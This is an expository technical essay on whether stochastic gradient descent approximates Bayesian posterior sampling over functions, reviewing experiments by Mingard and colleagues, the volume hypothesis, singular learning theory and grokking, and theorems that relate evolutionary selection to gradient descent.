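SGD often fails to sample from the posterior over weights, but people who use a network mostly care about its predictions, and many settings of the weights give the same predictions. In the model $y=uwx$, for example, $(u,w)=(2,0.5)$ and $(u,w)=(1,1)$ both give $y=x$. SGD could therefore draw weights from a distribution far from the posterior and still learn each input–output function with roughly its posterior probability. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training the same network up to a million times and counting how often it learned each function.

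### Two probabilities for each function

Mingard and colleagues identified a function with the labels that a network gives to a fixed set of test inputs. With 100 test images and two possible labels, there are $2^{100}$ functions, or about $10^{30}$. They considered only networks that label every example in the training set $S$ correctly, and compared two probabilities for each function $f$:

- $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f\mid S)$ is the probability that training on $S$ from random initial weights ends in $f$.
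- $P_B(f\mid S)$ is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes $f$, given that it fits $S$.

The second is a posterior. Its prior $P(f)$ is the chance that random weights give $f$, and its likelihood is 1 if $f$ fits the training data and 0 if it doesn't. For a function that fits, Bayes' rule gives

$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The data only eliminate functions. The ranking of the survivors depends on how much of the weight space each one occupies, much as the number of genotypes matters in free fitness.

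Suppose that three functions fit the data and occupy 90%, 9% and 1% of the volume of fitting weights. The table shows what 1,000 training runs might produce, with standard deviations for the case in which SGD matches the posterior:

| Function | Share of fitting volume | Runs if SGD matches | Runs with a mild bias | Runs with a strong bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 900 ± 9 | 700 | 50 |
| B | 9% | 90 ± 9 | 250 | 50 |
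| C | 1% | 10 ± 3 | 50 | 900 |

With the strong bias, SGD usually finds a function that random sampling would find once in a hundred draws. The mild bias is easier to miss because it preserves the ranking and keeps every count within a factor of five of the expected one, so a plot on logarithmic axes would show a good correlation. But 50 runs ending in C are far too many for the two distributions to be equal. If A, B and C misclassify 1, 2 and 10 of the 100 test images, the mild bias also raises the average error from 1.2% to 1.7%. A different bias could just as well favour the more accurate functions and lower the error.

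### A million training runs

In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. They used 10,000 images for training and 100 for testing. They ran SGD a million times, stopping each run as soon as the network classified all the training images correctly.

Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process to estimate the posterior. They couldn't estimate it by drawing random weights, because hardly any random network fits 10,000 images. As the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, with covariances that depend on the architecture. They used a standard formula to condition this distribution on the training labels, drew a million sets of test outputs from the result, and converted each output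 to a label by its sign. This works for a squared-error loss, but they needed a further approximation for the more common logarithmic loss.

The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the posterior. A few dozen functions made up 90% of the probability in each sample. A function's probabilities under SGD and the posterior typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

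Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on other data and architectures, with 10,000 to a million runs each. These included convolutional networks for pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), a recurrent network for film reviews and a small network for measurements of the ionosphere. They also replaced plain SGD with the adaptive variants Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop. In every case, functions' probabilities in the posterior correlated with their probabilities among trained networks, though less strongly for the reviews and the ionosphere. When they added max-pooling, a layer that suits image data, to a convolutional network, the most accurate function became more probable both in the posterior and among networks trained with Adam. They concluded that the preference for functions that generalise (do well on new data) is mostly present before training, in how the architecture maps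 weights to functions.

$P_{\mathrm{SGD}}$ measures how many starting points lead to a function, while $P_B$ measures how much parameter space the function occupies. If functions differ in volume by many orders of magnitude, more starting points should usually lead to those with much larger volumes. This explanation, from Mingard and colleagues, doesn't require SGD to reach a stationary distribution. They compare the effect to the "arrival of the frequent" in evolution, in which a population reaches RNA shapes roughly in proportion to how often random sequences produce them.

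### Settings and data that weakened the match

The posterior does not depend on batch size or learning rate, so any effect they have is a departure from it. With Adam and the logarithmic loss, the average error on the digits rose from 1.13% for batches of 32 to 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for batches of 512 lowered the error to 2.14%, close to the 2.20% for batches of 128. With a squared-error loss, larger batches improved the results instead. Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects. That is fair on a scale of $10^{30}$ functions, but more than doubling the error rate matters to anyone who uses the network.

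Wrong labels had a larger effect. After Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability, but only 24.3% of the probability under the optimiser. The average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior. Noisy labels give accurate functions less of an advantage in the posterior, so differences in volume no longer outweigh the other influences on training. The correlation tightened as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. SGD therefore approximates the posterior only on some problems.

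### Reasons to discount the agreement

The 913 shared functions are not independent confirmations, and much of the match could come from similar error rates on a few dozen difficult digits. Mingard and colleagues found that networks misclassify some test images much more often than others, and that these errors are roughly independent. Suppose only two images are hard, with independent error probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The four possible functions then have probabilities of 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06, and two methods with the same error probabilities for the two images will give the same probabilities for all four functions.

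The Gaussian process matched SGD much better than did the neural tangent kernel, which is an idealised theory of gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. The kernel's average error was similar, at 1.69%, but the functions it found covered only 65.8% of the probability under SGD.

The posterior itself was an approximation. For squared error, the Gaussian process conditions on outputs near the target values of −1 and 1, whereas the definition of $P_B$ requires only the correct labels. The approximation also assumes infinitely wide networks. Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the argument therefore doesn't apply to practical networks.

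In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) show where this assumption fails. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on a task whose answer depends on only a few of the inputs, using Langevin dynamics to sample weights from the finite network's own posterior. Once the training set passed a critical size, a few units abruptly specialised in the relevant inputs and the error fell quickly. The infinite-width theory doesn't include this specialisation and predicts only gradual improvement. The comparison is between two posteriors, so it doesn't show how plain SGD behaves. But it means that a match with the Gaussian process on easy images may not extend to tasks where a network has to discover which features matter.

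### Replacing SGD with random search

Even perfect agreement with the posterior wouldn't show that SGD does anything Bayesian. If good functions take up most of the volume of an architecture's weight space that fits the training data, many different search methods will tend to find them. Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. They reported that the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, and attributed generalisation mainly to the volumes of different solutions, an explanation known as the volume hypothesis.

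Peleg and Hein traced the result to initial weights so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network fitted the data, which left almost no gradient for further improvement. They repeated the test with 2,000 networks, each trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Random search reached an average accuracy of 82.8%, SGD with the large initial weights reached 83.6%, and SGD with standard initial weights reached 96.3%. When they started SGD from networks that random search had found, it improved nearly all of them, even though these networks already fitted the data perfectly.

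Widening the networks helped SGD but not random search, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks were less accurate under random search and either less accurate or no better under SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. Their training sets had at most 32 images, because the computation needed for random search grows exponentially with the number of examples.

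Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 images with a more efficient method. Their algorithm wanders through possible weights and becomes less likely to return to any combination of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The penalty needed to equalise the visits reveals how many networks have each combination. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, with ten classes of images. For their basic network on MNIST, the test accuracies were:

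| Training images | Typical random network that fits | SGD | Gradient descent on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow, which would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those from larger datasets. This conclusion depends on whether the advantage is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the table, as the training set grows from 30 to 600 images, the gap in error rate between random networks and full gradient descent falls from 30 to 13.5 percentage points, but the ratio of their error rates rises from 1.7 to 2.2. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Full gradient descent also beat SGD in all nine of Pakman and colleagues' MNIST comparisons, so the advantage over random networks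 can't come from the noise of small batches.

Larger datasets have produced the opposite ranking. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) borrowed methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the weight space belongs to networks with a given training loss and test performance. They report in the 2026 published version that the networks occupying the most space generally did better than those trained with SGD, especially when the networks were narrow. Pakman and colleagues point out that in one example this advantage vanished once the network was wide enough.

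### How an architecture can favour good functions

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) reproduced Chiang and colleagues' finding with a different loss function, but the finding did not hold for an architecture they had designed to lack the usual preference for simple functions. Ordinary networks can also represent bad functions that fit the training data, but random weights seldom produce them. This suggests that the finding depends mainly on how weights translate into functions, and less on the loss.

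Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random choice can be enough. Their learner picks weights uniformly at random, within fixed limits, from all those that fit $n$ training examples. Suppose the network is $W$ units wide and $D$ layers deep, and a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can already explain the data. With high probability, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is then at most about

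$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. For a large network with $W=1{,}000$ and $D=10$, and a small one with $w=10$ and $d=2$, the numerator is 200,000, although the large network has about nine million weights. The large network can imitate the small one in so many ways that these imitations outweigh the weights that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. The proof involves no optimiser. It therefore supports the architecture as a sufficient source of generalisation, but it leaves open whether SGD does better or worse than random choice.

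Random search is infeasible for language models. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) study Pythia 31M, a model with 31 million weights. They estimate that randomly drawn weights would behave almost exactly like the trained ones about once in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ draws. They think training real networks probably does not sample from the posterior, partly because SGD gets the shape of the distribution within a low-loss region wrong. They endorse the weaker claim that SGD ends in each separate low-loss region with probability proportional to the region's volume. In their measurements, networks that generalised badly had smaller volumes around them. This is expected if the weaker claim is true, but a direct test would require counting how often training ends in each region.

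### Ranking regions by loss and effective dimension

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how posterior probability is divided between regions of weight space when the weights are partly redundant. It measures redundancy with the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, defined so that the volume of weights with loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ decreases.

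For one weight with loss $\theta^2$, the good weights lie between $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. An ordinary bowl in $k$ dimensions has $\lambda=k/2$. The loss $(uw-1)^2$ has two weights, but moving along its curved valley doesn't change the loss, so $\lambda$ is still $\tfrac12$ and the effective dimension $2\lambda$ is 1.

For $n$ examples, the free energy of a region (minus the logarithm of its unnormalised posterior probability) is approximately

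$$F\approx nL+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $L$ is the lowest average loss in the region. Suppose region M fits the training data perfectly and has $\lambda=50$, while region G has an average loss of 0.01 and $\lambda=20$. With 10,000 examples, $F$ is about 461 for M and 284 for G, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours G. Above about 31,000 examples, the better fit outweighs the higher dimension and the preference switches to M. If the two regions fit equally well, the one with the lower coefficient wins, and its advantage grows with $n$.

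### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, interpret this as a move from a region of parameter space where the network memorises the examples to one with a lower learning coefficient where it captures the rule. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units 100 times on addition modulo 53 (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 53) and tracked the coefficient in each run using only the training data. On average, the coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums rose sharply, while training accuracy hardly changed.

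The case for a move to a simpler region depends on the measured decline in the coefficient, because the formulas Cullen and colleagues derive for it don't establish that the generalising region is simpler. For this network, the formula for memorisation gives at most 27,136, and the one for generalisation gives 80,896. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is calculated with the hidden layer's weights frozen. Cullen and colleagues describe the second as a reference value that a trained network may fall below, for instance if it uses fewer distinct hidden units.

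That decline is evidence about training, because the optimiser moved the weights on its own, but it doesn't show that SGD samples from the posterior. If the generalising region has most of the posterior probability, a network is a poor sample from the posterior during the long time it spends memorising. On a task like this, Mingard and colleagues' stopping rule would usually end training at the memorising function. On MNIST, by contrast, they found similar agreement when they continued training with Adagrad for another 64 passes through the data. The theory also describes what happens as the dataset grows, whereas grokking happens over time with a fixed dataset. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that how the posterior relates to the dynamics of SGD is still an open question.

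### Samplers started from a trained network

Researchers usually estimate the learning coefficient by running a sampler that starts at the network's current weights and is pulled back toward them. The more the average loss rises as the sampler moves around, the higher the estimate. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested five such samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which the exact coefficient is known.

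Every sampler gave accurate averages at some step size, but many runs of SGLD, the standard method, diverged at the step sizes where its average was accurate. A version that rescales each weight's step using recent gradients, as RMSprop does, worked over a wider range of step sizes and ranked the coefficients of different networks more reliably. On a small language model, it gave consistent estimates throughout training, whereas SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without any obvious warning. The standard proofs that SGLD converges don't apply to deep linear networks, because they assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows that these networks exceed.

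These results affect how far one can trust a measured coefficient, including the one in the grokking study. They provide little information about how SGD reached the weights where the sampler started. An accurate sampler could measure the region around a finished network, but researchers would still have to repeat the training many times and count how many runs end in each region to find out whether training favours large ones.

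## Theorems that equate evolution with gradient descent

The earlier results compared each process with a Bayesian posterior. Other theorems equate evolution with gradient descent directly. They define evolution differently, as one network that mutates, a network that is replaced by its best mutant, an infinite population without mutation, or a single lineage within an infinite population. Several of them depend on the same short calculation.

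### Selection on a bell curve

Suppose that a trait $x$ follows a bell curve in a population, with mean $\theta$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that fitness is proportional to $\exp(-\eta g x)$. Here $g$ is the slope of a loss at $\theta$ and $\eta$ is the strength of selection, so individuals with a lower loss leave more offspring. Selection multiplies the bell curve by fitness, and completing the square in the exponent gives

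$$-\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\eta g x=-\frac{\big(x-(\theta-\eta\sigma^2 g)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

The right-hand side is a bell curve with the same variance, but its mean has moved from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta\sigma^2 g$. For many traits at once, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, selection turns $\mathcal N(\theta,\Sigma)$ into $\mathcal N(\theta-\eta\Sigma g,\Sigma)$. This shift in the mean is one step of gradient descent, with the population's variance acting as a learning rate.

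For example, suppose that plants have a mean height of 20 cm with a variance of 4 cm², and that each extra centimetre raises fitness by about 5%, so that log fitness has a slope of 0.05. If offspring have the same height as their parents, the mean rises by $4\times0.05=0.2$ cm in one generation. With half the variance, it would rise by only 0.1 cm. The mean rises without anything in the population computing the slope, because taller plants already exist and leave more offspring.

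The variance stays the same only because log fitness is linear here. Near a peak, log fitness curves downwards, so selection trims both tails of the distribution. If the curvature is $-c$, the new variance is $1/(1/\sigma^2+c)$. For the plants, a curvature of $-0.01$ would reduce the variance from 4 to 3.85.

The Price equation extends the result to traits that don't follow a bell curve. If offspring resemble their parents on average, the change in the mean is exactly

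$$\Delta\bar x=\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(x,\frac{w}{\bar w}\right)=\sigma^2 f,$$

where $f$ is the slope of the straight line that best fits relative fitness against the trait. For traits that do follow a bell curve, Russell Lande's equation from the 1970s replaces this fitted slope with a gradient:

$$\Delta\bar z=G\,\nabla\ln\bar W .$$

Here $\bar z$ is the list of mean traits, $G$ is the covariance matrix of the traits' heritable part, and $\bar W$ is the population's mean fitness. *Direct From Darwin* points out that this is gradient ascent and that biologists were using it long before anyone trained deep networks.

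Lande's gradient is the slope of mean fitness, which averages the fitness landscape over the trait values in the population. Suppose fitness has small peaks and dips one centimetre apart. A population with a standard deviation of 2 cm spans several of them, so they almost cancel out. With a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, 82% of their height remains. Selection therefore follows the slope at a single point, as SGD does, only if the population varies little. In a more varied population, the averaging favours broad peaks over narrow ones, an effect related to survival of the flattest.

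### A Bayesian learner that never becomes more certain

Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, applies the same calculation to a learner's beliefs about a network's parameters. The bell curve now describes those beliefs, and the factor $\exp(-\eta g\cdot x)$ replaces the likelihood. The mean of the bell curve then follows SGD exactly at every step, for any fixed covariance matrix.

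This factor differs from an ordinary likelihood in two ways. SGD computes $g$ at the current mean, so the factor depends on the prior. The factor also leaves the variance unchanged, so the posterior is no narrower after a million batches than at the start.

A proper likelihood would narrow the belief. Suppose a learner's belief about one number has variance 1, and each observation has an error variance of 9. The first observation moves the mean a tenth of the way towards the observed value, which is an SGD step with a learning rate of 0.1, and reduces the variance to 0.9. The learning rate falls to 0.05 after ten observations and to 0.009 after a hundred. Keeping it at 0.1 requires adding 0.1 to the variance after every observation. Balsubramani obtains SGD from a proper Gaussian likelihood by adding random process noise that "reheats" the belief each time.

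In a filter, process noise means the hidden quantity may have moved since the last observation. SGD with a constant learning rate therefore corresponds to a Bayesian tracking a moving target, even when the dataset never changes. The mutating population in a constant environment had the same mismatch. Balsubramani contrasts this with an earlier exact result about the Kalman filter, the standard filter for Gaussian noise. If the parameters are assumed fixed, this filter matches a version of gradient descent whose steps shrink as the filter's uncertainty shrinks.

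Balsubramani uses the recursion to account for each step's progress towards a chosen reference point $u$:

$$\eta\,g\cdot(\theta_t-u)=I_t-I_{t+1}+\tfrac12\eta^2\,g^{\top}\Sigma g .$$

The quantity $I_t$ is half the squared distance from $\theta_t$ to $u$, scaled by $\Sigma^{-1}$, and equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell curves centred on those points. If $\theta_t=2$, $u=0$, $g=2$, $\Sigma=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the left side is 0.40. On the right, the fall in $I$ from 2 to 1.62 contributes 0.38, and the last term adds 0.02. Balsubramani acknowledges that the equality is classical algebra and that only the interpretation of its terms is new. The equality holds for any sequence of slopes, including one that makes a network worse.

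### One network that mutates

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, treat a much simpler process as evolution. They repeatedly make a random change to all the weights of a single network, with variance $\mu^2$ for each weight, and use the Metropolis rule to accept or reject the change, with the loss $L$ as the energy and $\beta$ as the inverse temperature.

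With tiny mutations, the average movement is easy to calculate. Suppose there is one weight and the loss has a positive slope $L'$. Mutations go up and down equally often. The rule accepts every mutation downhill, but rejects an uphill mutation of size $\varepsilon$ with a probability of about $\beta L'\varepsilon$. These rejections leave an average displacement of

$$-\frac{\beta\mu^2}{2}\,L' .$$

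The network therefore descends the gradient with a learning rate of $\beta\mu^2/2$, plus random noise of variance $\mu^2$ per step, which makes the process a form of Langevin dynamics. At first, the noise is larger than the descent. With $\mu=0.01$, $\beta=10$ and a slope of 1, the average movement per step is 0.0005 and the typical random movement is 0.01. The accumulated descent takes about 400 steps to match the accumulated noise.

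If the rule accepts only mutations that don't raise the loss, the average step has length $\mu/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\mu$, however steep the loss is. To avoid overly long steps, practitioners sometimes rescale gradients in a similar way.

Whitelam and colleagues tested this second rule on a network with 90 parameters that learned a sine wave. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. The average of 100 runs also matched gradient descent for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. In a network of that size, the random part of a typical step is about 150 times as long as the part along the gradient. The theorem therefore describes the average of many networks far better than it describes any single network. The agreement disappeared when the mutations were too large.

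The stationary distribution of this process is proportional to $\exp(-\beta L)$, so with a suitable loss it can sample from a posterior exactly, which SGD usually doesn't do. Its learning rate and temperature are also separate, because changing the mutation size alters the speed of the process but not its long-run distribution.

### From the Metropolis rule to fixation

*Direct From Darwin* objects that the Metropolis rule and its temperature come from physics, so the theorem is of no use to evolutionary biologists. But the same argument works for any rule that gives mutants a higher chance of success the greater their fitness advantage, provided that mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction and the fitness function is fixed. For each mutation that raises fitness, the opposite mutation lowers it by the same amount and succeeds less often. The components of successful mutations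 perpendicular to the gradient cancel on average, so the mean step is along the gradient.

The probability that a mutant takes over a uniform population meets these conditions. For a very small advantage $s$, the formula for the Moran model reduces to

$$\pi\approx\frac1N\left(1+\frac{(N-1)\,s}{2}\right).$$

A population of size $N$ in which mutation is rare therefore follows the same noisy descent as the network, with inverse temperature $\beta=N-1$ and negative log fitness as the loss. The population needs about $N$ times as many mutations as the network to go as far, because most mutants die out. The inverse temperature is the exponent from the theory of free fitness, so in this case it comes from population genetics.

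Calling this process "stochastic gradient descent" (SGD) is still questionable, because that name refers to noise from sampling batches of data. Suppose every training example that pushes one weight up by 1 pushes another up by 3. SGD's noise then always moves the two weights together in that ratio, whereas random mutations move them independently. The mutation model also has no dataset. Its fitness function is known exactly, and its randomness comes from the mutations and from chance in which ones spread.

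Another objection is that the step length needn't depend on the slope, whereas in SGD it does. Under the rule that accepts only improvements, gentle and steep slopes produce the same average movement. This is less serious, because Adam and similar optimisers also rescale their steps. The difference in noise matters more for the comparison with a posterior, because the shape of the noise determines the stationary distribution.

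### Keeping the best of many mutants

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) bases a class of algorithms on a population-genetics model by John Gillespie and Allen Orr. The model assumes one copy of each gene, strong selection, and mutations so rare that each can spread before the next arrives. Each algorithm creates random mutants within a fixed distance of the current network, measures the loss of each separately, and keeps the best.

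The theorem compares this with an SGD step on the same batch. If the distance is small, the loss is approximately linear within it, and the lowest reachable point lies directly opposite the gradient. As the number of mutants grows, the best one gets closer to that point. The expected difference from the SGD step tends to zero as the number of mutants goes to infinity and the learning rate goes to zero. Because both methods use the same batch, this theorem does keep the noise of SGD. It needs a nonzero gradient, so it doesn't apply at a minimum, where every mutation is harmful.

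The number of mutants needed is enormous, because even in a network with only 100 parameters, a random direction has about a 1 in $10^{31}$ chance of lying within 30 degrees of the gradient. Kucharavy and colleagues concede that approximating the gradient this closely is unrealistic above about 100 parameters. They suggest that large networks have many useful directions, so a random search needs to find only one.

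They tested the idea on a network with 9,854 parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits. With 20 mutants per step and settings copied from SGD, it passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps, compared with 10% for guessing, so selection worked. But the best of 20 random directions in a space of that size typically lies about 89 degrees from the gradient. The experiment therefore shows that a network can improve through steps that barely resemble SGD's, which is different from what the theorem proves.

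Kucharavy and colleagues also found that the mutations that improved the network were nearly perpendicular to one another, and inferred that an algorithm gains nothing by combining them. This doesn't follow, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each improving mutation still has a small component along the gradient, and the other components tend to cancel when the mutations are averaged. With 9,854 parameters and a locally linear loss, the average of 10,000 improving directions is about 51 degrees from the gradient, much closer than a typical one of those directions. The mean of a large population can follow the gradient for the same reason, even though no individual mutant does.

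The greedy rule is also harsher than natural selection, because it never loses its best mutant to chance.

### The closest match to the replicator equation

Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022), in *Conjugate Natural Selection*, look for the form of gradient descent that best imitates the replicator equation. They use its continuous-time version, in which a type $h$ with loss $L(h)$ changes its share $\rho(h)$ at the rate

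$$\dot\rho(h)=\rho(h)\,\big[\bar L-L(h)\big],$$

where $\bar L$ is the population's mean loss. Following every share separately is impossible when there are very many types. A modeller might therefore describe the whole population with a few parameters, such as the mean and variance of a bell curve. But selection can produce shapes that no bell curve can match.

The theorem identifies the best compromise at each moment. Among all the ways of changing the few parameters, natural gradient descent comes closest to the growth rates that the replicator equation prescribes, with the squared errors averaged over the population. Natural gradient descent divides the slope of $\bar L$ by the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a small change in a parameter alters the distribution. For the mean of a bell curve, the Fisher information is $1/\sigma^2$, so the rule becomes

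$$\dot\theta=-\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial\bar L}{\partial\theta}.$$

This rule is a continuous-time counterpart of Lande's equation. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the replicator equation becomes Bayesian updating, and the rule gives the closest approximation to that updating.

The closest match can still be poor. Suppose two types of equal fitness lie at $-1$ and $+1$, with worse types between them. Under the replicator equation, a population centred on zero splits into two groups. A bell curve of fixed width centred exactly on zero doesn't move, and a narrow one that starts slightly to one side ends up at one peak and misses the other. As Raab and colleagues acknowledge, an optimal fit is useful only if the chosen family of distributions suits the problem. The theorem also guarantees only the smallest error in the rate of change at each moment, so errors can still accumulate.

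Because a bell curve gives every value some probability, the fit also allows types that selection had eliminated to return without mutation, which can't happen under the replicator equation.

The theorem's main limitation for ordinary network training is that $\theta$ describes a whole population of candidates, whereas in SGD it is a single candidate. Each gradient calculation in the theorem averages over that population.

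### A law that no observation could contradict

Frank's general expression covers both cases:

$$\Delta\theta=Mf+b+\xi .$$

The derivation starts with a mean value $\bar\theta$ over types with shares $q_i$. The mean can change because the shares change or because the types themselves change. The Price equation separates the two:

$$\Delta\bar\theta=\sum_i\Delta q_i\,\theta_i+\sum_i q_i'\,\Delta\theta_i .$$

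Frank rewrites the first sum as $Mf$, where $M$ is the covariance matrix of the types and $f$ is the slope of the line that best fits relative fitness. The second sum is the bias $b$. For example, if two equally common types have values 1 and 3 and relative fitnesses 0.8 and 1.2, the variance of the values is 1 and the fitted slope is 0.2, so selection raises the mean from 2 to 2.2. If all offspring also have values 0.1 lower than their parents, the bias is $-0.1$ and the mean rises only to 2.1. Frank then adds a zero-mean noise term $\xi$, which doesn't come from the Price equation.

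To include SGD, Frank lets the types converge on a single parameter list, so that the fitted slope becomes a gradient. The covariance matrix would then shrink to zero, so another quantity has to replace it, such as a learning rate or a measure of the curvature of the loss. Frank justifies this by arguing that a covariance matrix is mathematically equivalent to any other matrix that rescales distances. They do play the same role in the formula, but a biologist can measure $M$ in a population, whereas a programmer chooses it in SGD.

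The law only divides change into parts and is, in Frank's words, "not an empirical hypothesis". It also applies to a population that deteriorates. If a storm happens to kill the taller plants, their deaths lower their relative fitness, $f$ is negative, and the equation still holds. Frank claims that the shared notation reveals connections between methods, such as the similar roles of the covariance matrix in selection and the inverse curvature in Newton's method of optimisation.

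*Direct From Darwin* accepts this as a genuine unification but calls it taxonomic, because it can sort the parts of any optimiser into $M$, $f$, $b$ and $\xi$ but can't show whether an evolving population could behave like that optimiser. Answering that question requires a model in which mutation and drift determine the noise.

### Following one lineage through an infinite population

*Direct From Darwin* models an infinite asexual population whose genotypes are points in a continuous space. In each generation, selection multiplies the share of every genotype by its fitness $F$, and then random mutation adds a variance of $\mu^2$ in every direction. Fitness can differ between generations, for instance when a flood follows a drought.

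If the genotypes of a group within this population form a narrow bell curve with mean $\theta$ and covariance matrix $V$, selection moves the mean to $\theta+V\nabla\ln F(\theta)$, by the same calculation as for the plants. Mutation does not change the mean but widens the covariance to $V+\mu^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. After enough generations, the group becomes too wide for the slope of $\ln F$ at one point to describe fitness across the group.

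To keep the group narrow, one can divide it into smaller groups and follow one of them, chosen at random. A wide bell curve is a mixture of narrower ones whose means also follow a bell curve. The total covariance is the covariance within the groups plus the covariance of their means. If the new groups have covariance $V'$, their means must therefore have covariance

$$W=\mu^2 I-(V'-V).$$

The mean of the chosen group follows

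$$\theta'=\theta+V\,\nabla\ln F(\theta)+\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,W).$$

This is gradient ascent on log fitness with extra noise. The noise $\xi$ is the model's version of genetic drift, and the choice of $V'$ determines its size. Suppose $V$ is 0.05 and $\mu^2$ is 0.001 for a single trait:

| Variance of the next group, $V'$ | Variance of the drift, $W$ |
|---|---|
| 0.040 | 0.011 |
| 0.050 | 0.001 |
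| 0.051 | 0 |

The learning rate can fall at any speed, but a faster fall requires more drift. It can't rise by more than $\mu^2$ per generation, because the variance of the drift can't be negative. With the classical schedule $V=c/t$, the drift must have variance $\mu^2+c/(t^2+t)$.

Dividing the population into groups doesn't change how it evolves as a whole. As long as fitness doesn't depend on how common a genotype is, each group evolves separately. If each group's weight is multiplied by its mean fitness in every generation, adding the groups together gives back the whole population, however it was divided.

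The theorem also resolves part of the objection about noise. A random environment that affects a whole generation acts like a random batch, so it can give the gradient the correlated noise of SGD. But ordinary SGD has no additional drift, and without that drift the formula for $W$ allows no mutation when the learning rate is constant.

Without mutation, the learning rate can't stay constant, because it is the population's variance, and selection near a peak reduces that variance. If log fitness has a curvature of $-1$ and the learning rate is 0.02, one generation of selection reduces the variance to 0.0196. After 50 generations, about the number of steps SGD needs to get close to the minimum, it would be 0.01. A more exact version of the theorem includes this narrowing and implies that mutation must restore about 0.0004 of variance per generation to keep the rate constant. Mutation's role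 here is similar to that of reheating in Balsubramani's learner.

### Repairing Adam

With the right noise, many optimisers fit the theorem, because $V$ can have almost any shape. Adam does not, because it adds momentum, a running average of past gradients, to each step. Momentum keeps the parameters moving where the loss is flat, whereas a lineage in an evolving population can move there only by drift, since there is no selection.

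Adam also scales each parameter's step using both the current gradient and earlier ones. In the lineage model, the width of the groups has to be fixed before a group is chosen at random, so the width can't depend on the slope at the chosen group. Using only earlier gradients for the scaling solves this problem.

The repair for momentum changes the covariance. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of Adam's step sizes, $m$ the running average of past gradients, and $\beta_1$ the weight that Adam gives to the past. The new covariance is

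$$V=(1-\beta_1)\,D+\beta_1\,\frac{D\,m\,m^{\top}D}{m^{\top}D\,m}.$$

The second term stretches the group in the direction of past progress, which gives present selection more variance to act on in that direction. The step has the same form as Adam's if the current gradient equals $m$, but it is zero, apart from drift, if the current gradient is zero.

*Direct From Darwin* reports one test, on a function of two variables with a narrow, curved ridge that leads to a peak. Adam and the repaired version both reached the peak, while gradient ascent with equal variance in every direction drifted almost at random, because the steepness across the ridge forced it to take tiny steps. The paper calls the repair minor, but its own figures suggest a larger change. The repaired version multiplies the momentum at every step by a factor that had a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 28 during the test,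 whereas in Adam the factor is always 1. A test in two dimensions also can't show whether the repaired version would train a large network as well as Adam does.

### A temperature that depends on the observer

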